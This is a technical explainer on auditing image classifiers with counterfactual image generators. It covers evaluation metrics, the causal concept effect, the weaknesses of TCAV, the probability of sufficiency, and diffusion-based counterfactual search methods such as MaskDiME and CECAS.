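Scores from different papers are hard to compare. When Vishnubhatla and colleagues tested the hierarchical autoencoder on the same four CelebA attributes in 2026, its F1 for age was 0.246, compared with 0.654 in another paper. An auditor should therefore test a generator on the pictures the audit will use rather than rely on published rankings.

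### How good scores mislead

A program that returns every image unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. When Monteiro and colleagues tested such a program on coloured digits, both errors were 0.00, but it showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, about the rate of guessing. They also tested an autoencoder without its encoder, which ignores the original image and draws a new digit with the requested attributes. It showed the right digit 97.1% of the time, but its composition error was 19.04, compared with 5.98 for the complete autoencoder. The complete autoencoder's error rose to 17.36 after ten edits that requested no change, by which point it had lost most of the details specific to the original image.

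Real methods fall between these extremes. When Rasal and colleagues edited glasses with a diffusion model, guidance raised effectiveness from 94.1 to 99.3 out of 100 but also raised the composition error from 0.034 to 0.196. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition, calling it ill-defined for guided generators. Guidance pushes the picture towards its attributes even when the edit leaves them unchanged, so the picture still changes. Inversion-free editing passes the composition test by construction, so its perfect score can't be used to judge its real edits.

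#### Predictors that share the shortcut

Effectiveness depends on the predictor. Suppose most old people in the training photographs have grey hair, and the predictor has learned to recognise age from hair colour. A generator that greys the hair but adds no wrinkles will then appear to have aged the face.

Monteiro and colleagues measured this problem with pictures of digits in which each digit had a typical colour, except for 1% of pictures where the colour was random. A digit predictor trained on these pictures was 90.67% accurate on pictures without the correlation, while a predictor trained without the correlation was 99.18% accurate. Resampling the training pictures so that digit and colour were independent raised the first predictor's accuracy to 96.70%. Using the weaker predictors barely changed the ranking of the generators. An auditor also has to know how much of the edit took place,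 however.

Resampling works only if the data contain exceptions. If every three is red, there are no green threes to sample more often, and the predictor can't learn to separate shape from colour.

A predictor can also make a good generator look bad. In the benchmark, F1 for baldness after edits to age was between 0.02 and 0.023 for all three generators. Melistas and colleagues think this is probably because so few people in the training data are bald.

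#### Realism and minimality

The FID compares whole collections of images, so it can't show whether each edited face still belongs to the right person. A model can also get a good FID without making the requested edit. In the 2026 test, the hierarchical autoencoder had the best FID for age, 2.2, because it mostly changed the picture's contrast instead of the person's age.

The CLD scores in the table are all close to 0.30, although the composition errors differ by a factor of more than 16. The plain autoencoder has the best CLD even though its faces are blurred. The formula may be part of the reason. A good edit of somebody's smile should be much closer to the original than a photograph of a stranger is. Almost every stranger with the old attribute value is then further from the original than the edit is, so p₂ is close to 1, as it would be if the program had returned the photograph unchanged.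 The measure therefore penalises an edit for preserving the person's identity.

Checking the other attributes directly is easier to interpret. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) did this for edits to the volume of individual brain regions. For four of the regions, every model tested had larger errors in the attributes that should have stayed the same than in the edited attribute. One of these models had excellent composition scores even after ten passes.

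Predictors can check only labelled attributes. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) looks for other changes with a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and produces text. The model describes the original and edited frames in detail, leaving out the attributes in the causal graph, and a second program measures how similar the two descriptions are. This could reveal that an edit added glasses, but it would probably miss a change in skin texture that nobody would mention but a classifier might use.

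### Checks before an audit

No single check is enough, so an auditor should combine several that fail in different ways.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Make an empty edit, once and ten times | Lost detail and gradual changes of identity | A program that never makes the requested change |
| Estimate the edited factor with an independent predictor trained on rebalanced data | Ignored and partial edits | A shortcut with no exceptions in the data |
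| Estimate every other listed factor | Unwanted changes to those factors | Changes to unlisted factors, and some errors in the graph |
| Undo the edit | Information lost during the edit | A wrong change that reverses itself, such as the smile |
| Compare the edited versions of different photographs | The same stock face for many people | Errors in a single photograph |
| Ask people or a vision-language model to describe both pictures | New objects, altered backgrounds and visible artefacts | Faint patterns that only a classifier detects |
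| Run the method on simulated images with known counterfactuals | Failure to recover the right noise or equations | Differences between the simulation and real photographs |

Vishnubhatla and colleagues provide two reference scores needed to judge effectiveness. One is the score for leaving the photograph unedited, and the other is the score for generating a new face with the requested attributes while ignoring the photograph. For beards, these F1 scores were 0.050 and 0.312. An edit that scored 0.361 therefore did better than the same generator did when it didn't have to preserve a person, although the score looks poor in isolation. They also disregard a method's closeness to the original if its effectiveness is in the lowest quarter of the range between the two reference scores, so that a method doesn't get credit for preserving a face it didn't edit.

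Checking the other factors can expose a missing graph more easily than a wrong one. When the lamp moved in *Causal-Adapter*'s drawings of a pendulum and its shadow, the error in the pendulum's angle was 0.183 without a graph, 0.040 with a wrong graph and 0.035 with the correct one. The error in the shadow's length did reveal the wrong graph, but an auditor working with photographs would not have the true length for comparison.

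If some edits fail, the auditor can discard them but should report how many there were and whom they showed. If the generator fails mainly on bald men, discarding those edits leaves few bald men in the sample, and the classifier's average response on that sample may not match its average for the full collection.

The range of possible answers remains even if every check succeeds. For labelled factors, the auditor can calculate the resulting range of effects on the classifier's score, as with an uncertain graph. For example, the invented attractiveness classifier from earlier lowers a face's score by 0.10 for old age and by 0.20 for grey hair. If between 25% and 50% of young men without grey hair would have it when old, ageing them lowers their average score by 0.15 to 0.20.

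## Measuring how much each factor drives the decision

Once a generator has passed these checks, an auditor can run its images through the classifier and measure the response. The result depends on which images the auditor compares and on whether the auditor is measuring an average effect or the effect on a particular decision.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the *causal concept effect* of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

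E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(I) is the classifier's score for one label on image I, and E is the average over images. Medical researchers call this quantity an average treatment effect; in this case, the concept is the treatment and the score is the outcome. If the effect is 0.58, the average score is 0.58 higher when the concept is switched on in every image than when it is switched off. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use the term *individual causal concept effect* for how much the edit changes the score of a single input.

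Without the do, the formula becomes

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

This plain difference compares pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't. It needs no generator, so it is much easier to calculate.

### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues compared the two formulas on drawings of a single bar. The label was the bar's orientation (horizontal or vertical), and the concept was its colour (red or green). A program drew the pictures, so the team could repaint any bar without moving or resizing it and calculate the true effect of colour exactly. They trained a small network on each of several mixes of colour and orientation.

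For comparison, one column of the table gives the plain difference calculated for a network that recognises orientation perfectly and ignores colour, assuming equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars. The last column gives TCAV, a score based on the network's internal activations.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Plain difference | Plain difference if colour were ignored | TCAV |
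|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

In the first row, 60% of red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of green ones, so a network that ignores colour still labels red bars "horizontal" more often, by 0.20. The mix of pictures therefore accounts for almost all of the measured difference of 0.21. In the third row, the network does use colour, but the plain difference would have been nearly as large if it hadn't.

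A network may not use a feature even if it correlates strongly with the class in the training data. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red, the network ignored colour, so colour's true effect was zero. But the plain difference would have been about 0.80, and the TCAV score was 1.0.

The same confusion can affect audits of real systems. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong et al., 2020) studied classifiers that label faces as male or female. On photographs of members of parliament, the classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But almost no light-skinned women there had short hair, so skin colour and hair length were linked among the women. The team generated grids of faces that varied in chosen attributes, and asked people to label them because the generator sometimes changed other attributes too. On these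 faces, errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, and the team no longer found the bias by skin colour.

The error rate in the photographs was still higher for dark-skinned women, which matters to anyone in a similar population. The experiment is useful for choosing a remedy, because if short hair causes the errors, adding more dark-skinned women with long hair to the training data may not help.

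### Why TCAV overstates the effect

Been Kim, who also co-wrote the causal concept effect paper, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) with other colleagues in 2018. The method has three steps.

1. Feed the network pictures with and without the concept, and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction from one set towards the other is the *concept activation vector*, w.
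3. For each picture of the class under study, calculate how the class score changes with a tiny step along w. TCAV is the share of pictures for which the score rises.

The sensitivity for picture x is S(x) = ⟨∇h(x), w⟩, where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that a TCAV score near 1 means a mostly positive influence, 0.5 a neutral one and 0 a mostly negative one. The 0.76 in the first row of the table should therefore be compared with 0.5. Because the score doesn't measure the size of the influence, the 1.00 in the third row can't be compared directly with an effect of 0.58.

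In the bars example, the correlation between colour and orientation distorts the concept vector. Suppose a layer has one activation for orientation (+1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical) and one for colour (+1 for red, −1 for green), and the "horizontal" score depends only on the first, with gradient (1, 0). With the 60/40 mix, the average activations are (0.2, 1) for red bars and (−0.2, −1) for green ones. A common method uses the difference between these averages as the concept vector, so w = (0.4, 2). Then S = 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 2 = 0.4 for every picture, and TCAV is 1.0 although colour has no effect on the score. The small orientation component of w is enough to produce this result because TCAV counts the pictures with positive S, regardless of how large S is.

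A trained linear separator could avoid the tilt here, because colour has its own activation. But if a network's decision doesn't depend on colour, its later layers may no longer encode it. The separator can then distinguish "red" activations from "green" ones only by orientation, so it will use orientation.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples for the concept vector from one class, such as red and green horizontal bars, so that they don't differ in orientation. But with the 99/1 mix, only one horizontal bar in a hundred is green.

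TCAV also has a problem with reproducibility. If a concept has almost no influence, S is close to zero and tiny changes in w can reverse its sign. Collecting more examples makes w more stable but doesn't necessarily stabilise the score. The usual remedy, described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), is to repeat the procedure with several random sets of comparison pictures and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues instead replace each yes-or-no value with Φ(α·S), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets its steepness, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. This makes weak concepts easier to score consistently, but it doesn't correct the tilt in w. In the calculation above, the smoothed score would still be above 0.5 for every picture.

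### Two estimators built on a generative model

A program can't repaint real photographs as easily as images of bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder to generate the counterfactual images. Its decoder takes noise, a class label and the concept's value as input. They tried two ways of using the autoencoder.

- The *decoder-only* estimator draws random noise and generates two pictures from it, one with the concept and one without. It averages the difference in the classifier's score over many draws.
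- The *encoder-decoder* estimator starts from a real picture, infers its noise, and generates a version with the concept reversed. It then compares the classifier's scores for the real picture and the generated one.

The encoder-decoder estimator can explain a particular photograph or a chosen set, such as the classifier's mistakes. The decoder-only one can't.

The team tested both on bars, coloured digits, scenes and faces. For the scenes, they pasted the same object at the same size and position onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes that are easy to confuse. They chose similar classes because, with more distinct ones, the object's true effect on the classifier's output was zero. For the faces, the classifier predicted "man" or "woman" and the concept was blond hair. Each percentage in the table is the share of images in a class that had the concept.

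| Data | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes, 60% and 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Scenes, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Digits, strongest colour bias | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
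| Faces, 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| Faces, 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |

The decoder-only estimates are all close to the reference, but the encoder-decoder estimates capture only about half of the effect for bars and scenes with the 99/1 mix. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the gap. A likely cause is that the noise inferred from a red bar still contains some of its redness. The training data had very few green horizontal bars, so the decoder could learn to fit it without relying much on the colour it was given. If the "green" version stays partly red, the classifier's score changes too little. Comparing a real picture with a generated one also mixes the effect of the edit with that of reconstruction, which Dash and colleagues later avoided by comparing two generated pictures.

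The encoder-decoder estimator seems to do better on faces, but the reference there is weaker. Nobody can edit the hair in a photograph perfectly, so the team used edits by StarGAN, a generator that translates one photograph into another. They calculated the reference and the estimate the same way, from pairs of real and edited pictures, so the two might agree partly because they share errors.

On digits, estimates from an autoencoder with convolutional layers, which suit images, were 8–49% closer to the truth than those from a simpler autoencoder. Of the three classifiers the team tried, the most complex was the most affected by colour.

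#### A pair of glasses

In one of their face experiments, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on faces in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a photograph of a person with glasses a score of 0.88 for "woman". After the autoencoder removed the glasses, the score fell to 0.40, so the individual effect of the glasses was 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48, enough to reverse the label. In another example, for a classifier trained with glasses on 60% of the women and 40% of the men, the scores were 0.94 and 0.92, a difference of 0.02.

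### Positive and null controls

In most audits, the true effect isn't known, so there is nothing to compare the estimate with. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest two control tests of the generator, and they tried both on the coloured digits.

The *positive control* uses the label itself as the concept. Changing a 3 into a 7 should strongly affect a good digit classifier. For digits, the team measured effects as the average absolute change across the ten class scores. The maximum is 0.2, which occurs when, for example, the score for "3" falls from 1 to 0 and the score for "7" rises from 0 to 1, a total change of 2 across ten classes. The measured effect was 0.152. A value near zero would have suggested that the generator was ignoring the requested digit.

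The *null control* uses a concept that should have no effect. The team gave each picture a random yes-or-no label and measured an effect of 0.003.

Failing either test is a strong warning, but passing both is weaker evidence because the random label was uncorrelated with the digit, while the concepts that cause trouble in an audit are usually correlated with the class. A harder null control would use a visible concept that is correlated with the label in the audit data but that the classifier is known to ignore, like colour in the 60/40 bars.

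### The probability that a change suffices

A change in the average score doesn't tell us how many decisions would change. A score that falls from 0.95 to 0.65 leaves the label the same, while one that falls from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses it. Bjøru and colleagues therefore use the *probability of sufficiency*,

P(Ŷ after do(C = 1) is 1 | C = 0, Ŷ = 0).

This is the share of pictures with neither the concept nor the label that would gain the label if the concept were switched on.

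One test measured how often a single edit to a CelebA face changed a classifier's label from "young" to "old". Grey hair changed the label in 31.8% of cases, glasses in 0.2%, and removing makeup in almost none. For grey hair, the rate was 58.0% among men and 18.1% among women. The overall rate is closer to the women's because the test set had 986 eligible women and 519 eligible men. With equal numbers of each, the same classifier and edits would have given a rate of about 38%.

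Faults in the generator may have inflated these figures. The pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality, probably because few people in the data have it. CelebA also records age only as "young" or not, so the generator pulls every face towards a typical young or old one. When it adds a feature to the face of someone who is nearly old, it may also make them look younger, and that could be what reverses the label. An auditor can check for this by first regenerating the image without changing any feature and seeing whether the label changes.

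#### From averages to decisions

The average effect limits the probability of sufficiency but doesn't determine it. Suppose a classifier labels 20 of 100 faces "old" when none has grey hair and 50 when all do, and hair colour is unrelated to the other causes of the label. The average effect is 0.30. If grey hair never removes the "old" label, 30 of the other 80 faces gain it, so the probability of sufficiency is 37.5%. If grey hair removes the label from all 20 "old" faces, 50 of the other 80 must gain it, so the probability is 62.5%.

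Tian and Pearl derived general bounds of this kind in 2000. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) reviews them and adds partial knowledge of the causal graph as further constraints. It also covers the *probability of necessity*, which for a classifier is the share of pictures with both the concept and the label that would lose the label without the concept.

An auditor with matched pictures can run the classifier on both versions, so they don't need to bound its behaviour. The remaining uncertainty is about the pictures, particularly which other factors should change along with the chosen one.

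#### One face under several causal models

Bjøru and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a woman with neither grey hair nor glasses. Their classifier labels her "young", even after the generator ages her face. If the aged face also has grey hair, glasses or both, the label becomes "old". The probability that ageing would change the label is therefore the probability that she would have grey hair or glasses when old.

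| Causal model | Probability that ageing changes the label |
|---|---|
| Age doesn't affect hair or glasses | 0% |
| One complete set of equations | 12.1% |
| All equations that fit the graph and data | 12.1–13.8% |

To find the range in the last row, the team considered every possible rule for each factor. In their graph, hair colour depends on gender and age, which have four combinations. A rule determines whether the person has grey hair in each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, such as "never grey" or "grey only if old and male". The data give the frequency of grey hair in each combination, but many mixtures of the 16 rules produce the same four frequencies. An algorithm finds the mixtures that give the smallest and largest answers.

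The complete set of equations uses one chosen mixture of rules, which assumes that 77.4% of people never go grey, 15.1% go grey only if they are old men, 7.1% go grey in old age whatever their gender, and the other 0.4% follow two other rules. Under these assumptions, a young woman without grey hair has about a 7.4% chance of having it when old, and glasses account for the rest of the 12.1%.

These frequencies come from photographs of celebrities. If half of such women went grey with age, the probability would be at least 50% with the same classifier and photograph. The narrow range in the table shows only that, for this face, the probability varies little between equations that fit CelebA.

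### When an average hides opposite effects

An average effect near zero can hide many label changes in opposite directions, as it did for the brightened photographs in Dash and colleagues' audit. Bjøru and colleagues found opposite effects in their attractiveness classifier. The table shows how often one edit changed a young person's label from "not attractive" to "attractive". It also gives the same edits' TCAV scores, which are based on faces of all ages that the classifier had labelled "not attractive".

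| Edit | Women | Men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 8.5% | 21.4% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Remove a big nose | 57.4% | 14.7% | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add a pointy nose | 35.0% | 30.6% | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Add a smile | 24.2% | 18.1% | 0.642 | 0.588 |

Some women gained the "attractive" label when the generator added arched eyebrows, and others gained it when the generator removed them. These opposite effects would partly cancel out in an average. Averaging hides less for big noses, because removing them can gain the label for both sexes, though it does so almost four times as often for women.

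TCAV ranks arched eyebrows as the most helpful feature for both sexes. Some of the disagreement is expected, because a tiny step can raise nearly every score without moving any face past the threshold. But TCAV also implies that removing arched eyebrows almost never helps, whereas more than a fifth of the men gained the label after this change. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that other features correlated with arched eyebrows affected the TCAV score. The generator may also have changed more than the eyebrows.

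An auditor can avoid most of this cancelling by reporting label changes in each direction separately and splitting the results by any factor that might alter the effect. But the groups soon become small. Grey hair caused the youth classifier to label 81.4% of men with glasses as old, compared with 55.9% of men without them, but the first figure comes from only 43 photographs.

### Many edits of the same picture

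Comparing only a factor's "on" and "off" states can also miss an effect that rises and then falls. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of a young person whose hair goes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might score the person as older with grey hair but young again with white hair, since some young people bleach their hair. If the scores for "old" were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, the difference between the first and last pictures would be zero.

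Penzel and Denzler change a factor in the image gradually by strengthening an instruction to an image editor, then average the absolute slope of the classifier's score. To test whether the result could be chance, they shuffle the order of the scores 10,000 times and recalculate the average each time.

They tested this on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One had learned from ordinary pictures, and two from pictures in which fur colour was enough to tell the two animals apart. Darkening a dog's fur changed the label from both biased classifiers but not from the ordinary one. But the average slopes were nearly the same, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The slope was more informative for skin-lesion classifiers when the team pasted coloured patches onto pictures of melanoma. For one type of network, it was 0.0053 after training on data in which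 half of the harmless moles had such patches, and 0.0006 after training without patches.

Slopes for different factors are hard to compare, because the same increase in instruction strength may darken fur a lot but a background only slightly. In another test, Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable instead of using an image editor. CLIP matched the toys to the right names best when the toys stood sideways to the camera and worst when they faced towards or away from it.

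#### Sixteen versions of a chest X-ray

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, generate 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The classifier looks for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and its answer should not change with age or sex alone. From its 16 answers, they calculate several measures, including these:

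- the *flip rate*, which is the share of edited versions whose label differs from that of the original X-ray
- the variance of the score across versions
- the average loss, where a higher loss means worse predictions
- the loss on the worst version, or on the worst few.

To test the measures, the researchers made classifiers increasingly biased in nine steps and checked whether each measure rose. Averaged over three runs, the ordinary loss on unedited X-rays rose in 6.33 of the nine steps, the average loss over the edited versions in 8.66, and the loss on the worst version in 7.33. In one case, they added 1 to the classifier's raw score for every woman. The ordinary loss barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.443, while the average loss over the edited versions rose from 0.594 to 0.771.

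An audit can compute the flip rate and the variance without knowing who has the disease, but their absolute values are difficult to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of X-rays and tested them on another, the flip rate was 14.3% without any added bias, 15.8% with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% with the strongest age bias. Either the classifier without added bias already reacted to age and sex, or the edits also changed other things. Their flip rate can't distinguish between these explanations because they compare the edited versions with the original X-ray instead of with a reconstruction.

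Edited pictures can also make estimates for small groups more precise. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show women, the average score for women normally uses only those 100 pictures. A generator can supply a female version of all 1,000. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the resulting average varies less from sample to sample if the generator adds little enough noise. Their proof also assumes that the causal model is correct and that the average can be determined from ordinary data. If the women in the collection also tend to be older, for example, the average for women and the average after do(sex = female) are different quantities, so a more precise estimate of one is not a better estimate of the other.

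### Testing the scores against known effects

Scores on different scales can still rank concepts in the same order. Toker and colleagues compare explanation methods for language models on this basis, using texts generated from a known causal model. Their measure, *order-faithfulness*, is the share of comparisons in which a method ranks two concept changes in the same order as their true individual effects. The best methods overall used a model trained on the same data to find existing texts that resembled the missing counterfactual, but they still left considerable room for improvement. The results may not carry over to images, but the test would suit TCAV, whose scores have no common unit with causal effects.

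In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for image classifiers. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures that never contained the dark rim of a microscope lens, then audited it with pictures in which the rim's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. This is a harder null control than a random label because the rim is visible and correlated with the diagnosis. A linear probe, which measures how well a layer's activations predict a concept, attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the rim. Two scores based on concept activation vectors also stayed well above zero.

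Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. ICON considers all the listed concepts and the true label together, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one with the stronger link. This suppresses false alarms but can hide a weaker concept that the network uses. When the researchers trained other classifiers to rely on the artefact to different degrees, its share at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

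They also compared ICON with seven other methods on simulated images, where they could intervene to find each concept's true share. An error of 0 means a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 and the best alternative's was 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

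ICON doesn't edit images, so it needs no image generator. But it can't establish causes by itself, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with other tests. When ICON's results suggested that a classifier meant to detect binge drinking from brain scans was really using the subjects' sex, they retrained the classifier on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

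The method also measures how much of the variation in a network's output the listed concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, true age accounted for about 77% of the variation, and 30 other concepts together accounted for less than 1%. The remaining 22% or so could come from concepts missing from the list, or from listed concepts that affect the output in ways ICON's linear equations can't capture.

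## Finding influential factors that nobody listed

Every measurement so far starts from a factor that somebody has named, so none of them will reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark nobody thought to list. To find such a factor, a program can search for a small, realistic edit that changes the classifier's answer, and a person can then look at what the edit changed. The result is a counterfactual explanation, so it need not be consistent with any causal model of the scene.

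In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender added a watermark to the corner of CelebA face photographs. In one version of the data, the watermark was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. They trained a classifier to recognise smiles, then searched for edits that would change its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". One edit reshaped the mouth into a smile, which suggests that the classifier had learned a valid strategy. Another left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder, which exposes a shortcut.

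### Why a plain search produces noise

The obvious way to search is to adjust the pixels directly. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the usual objective as

λ · L(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x).

The first term is large when the classifier f doesn't give the edited picture x′ the desired label y′. The second is the distance between x′ and the original x. The gradient of the first term shows how to change each pixel to move f's output toward y′, so the program takes many small steps in that direction.

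This usually changes the label without changing anything a person would notice. A 128 × 128 colour image of a face consists of 49,152 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by a full unit, from black to full brightness, would move the classifier's score by only 0.01. Changing every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, in the direction that favours the new label would then move the score by 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 2. The edit looks like faint noise or is invisible. Researchers call a picture edited this way an *adversarial example*.

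The distance term doesn't prevent this, because adding noise changes the image less than adding a real smile would. Oueslati and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can satisfy both parts of the objective without showing which visible features matter. Classifiers trained to resist such noise have more meaningful gradients, but they are often less accurate, and an auditor who switched to one would no longer be explaining the original classifier.

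Most recent methods therefore use an image generator to keep the edited picture realistic. Delzer and Bender's search method, SCE, also trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, so that the search is less likely to stop at a meaningless change.

### One search, step by step

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) combines a diffusion model with a mask that limits the edit. It needs no training beyond that of the classifier and the diffusion model. To turn an unsmiling face into one that the classifier labels "smiling", it works as follows.

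1. The program adds noise to the photograph x, but only up to step 60 of 200, so much of the face survives. The noisy picture is z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where ε is random noise and a falls as the noise increases. If a = 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 with noise of 1 becomes 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.0.
2. The classifier was trained on clean pictures, so the program runs it on a current estimate of the clean picture instead of on z. At first, this estimate is the photograph itself. The program calculates a gradient from three penalties: one for not having the label "smiling", one for differing from the photograph in visual patterns, and one for differing pixel by pixel. The first pulls the picture towards the new label, and the other two pull it back.
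3. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the first penalty and makes a mask from the top 5%, slightly enlarged to join neighbouring pixels. For ageing a face, it uses the top 10%.
4. Inside the mask, the diffusion model removes a little noise, and the gradient from step 2 shifts the result. Outside the mask, the program inserts the original photograph with the appropriate amount of noise.
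5. The program makes a new estimate of the clean picture by subtracting the noise that the diffusion model predicts. If the model predicts noise of 0.9 for the pixel in step 1, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.6 · 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575. A second, smaller mask keeps only the most influential part of this estimate and restores the photograph elsewhere.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains. If the label hasn't changed, it starts again with more weight on the classifier's penalty.

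During development, Guo and colleagues noticed that as the estimate approaches the new class, the classifier's influence weakens and the two distance penalties dominate. The second mask keeps the classifier's influence strong by restoring more of the photograph in the estimate.

Without the masks, every edit still changed the label, but the edits altered 5.71 facial attributes on average and had an FID of 15.94 (FID measures realism, and lower is better). A fixed mask reduced these figures to 2.98 and 4.21. Masks that the program recalculates at each step reduced them further, to 2.78 and 0.71.

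Guo and colleagues compared their method with several earlier ones, three of which appear in the table below. DiME, from 2022, was the first to use a diffusion model for these searches. It fully denoises the picture at every step. ACE makes an adversarial edit, uses a diffusion model to filter out meaningless noise, and then restricts the edit to a fixed region. RCSB also edits within a fixed region. The table's last column covers edits between a sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) and a zebra.

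| Method | Smile: label changed | Smile: attributes altered | Smile: FID | Sorrel and zebra: label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.72 | 3.17 | 0.0% |
| ACE | 97.6% | 2.94 | 1.27 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.24 | 2.98 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 100.0% | 2.78 | 0.71 | 99.7% |

MaskDiME was also more than 30 times as fast as DiME. On street scenes, where a classifier decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, MaskDiME changed the decision every time, sometimes by changing the colour of a traffic light.

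MaskDiME's FID is low partly because it leaves most of the photograph unchanged. Guo and colleagues also compared edited faces with photographs of other people, which reduces this advantage. MaskDiME still did best, but its lead over ACE narrowed, with scores of 3.29 and 3.97. On horses and zebras, RCSB's pictures were more realistic than MaskDiME's.

None of these scores shows that an edit reveals the classifier's usual reasons, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that there are no correct answers to compare with. They illustrate how precise their edits are by matching them to a heatmap of the classifier, but this is weak support because the masks come from the same kind of gradient as the heatmap. Masks can also hinder the search, because they suit a watermark or a mouth but not a colour cast that covers the whole picture.

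### Steering the search away from shortcuts

When ACE made women's faces look older, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. The paper treats such changes as faults, and its method, CECAS, is meant to prevent them.

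CECAS first trains a network to split the classifier's internal features into two parts, one that determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the second part alone. During the search, CECAS penalizes edits that change the auxiliary classifier's output. A diffusion model removes noise, and a final step restores the parts of the photograph that didn't need to change.

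On higher-quality CelebA faces, CECAS changed the label in 97.9% of attempts for smiles and 96.2% for age, compared with 77.5% and 63.5% for ACE. On three pairs of animals from ImageNet, its rates were 83–100%, compared with 77–80% for ACE. These figures aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, who report 95.0% for ACE on the same smile task.

For an auditor, though, the dark chins may be the most useful result, because they could show that the classifier treats a beard as a sign of age, even on a woman's face. In Qiao and colleagues' own test, CECAS succeeded less often as they increased the penalty, and they conclude that shortcuts had driven many of the earlier label changes. The penalty therefore suppresses the evidence that an audit for shortcuts needs. They also had GPT-4o grade the edits, and it preferred CECAS on seven of eight tasks. But they had instructed it to consider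 whether the altered regions were causally relevant, so an edit that correctly exposed a watermark would have lost marks.

The split is also doubtful. Qiao and colleagues assume that the true causes of the label are independent of the spurious factors, but a shortcut arises because the two are correlated in the training data. If almost every smiling face has a bold watermark, a network trained to find features with a strong influence on the label could easily classify the watermark as a cause.

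### Editing one internal direction at a time

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, avoid a separate gradient search for each photograph. They use a foundation model such as CLIP, a large network trained for many purposes, to convert each photograph into a list of numbers. These numbers are coordinates in a space, and a *dictionary* contains directions in that space, each of which should correspond to one visible property. Some dictionaries are built from labelled concepts, but others are learned without labels, so nobody has to list the factors first.

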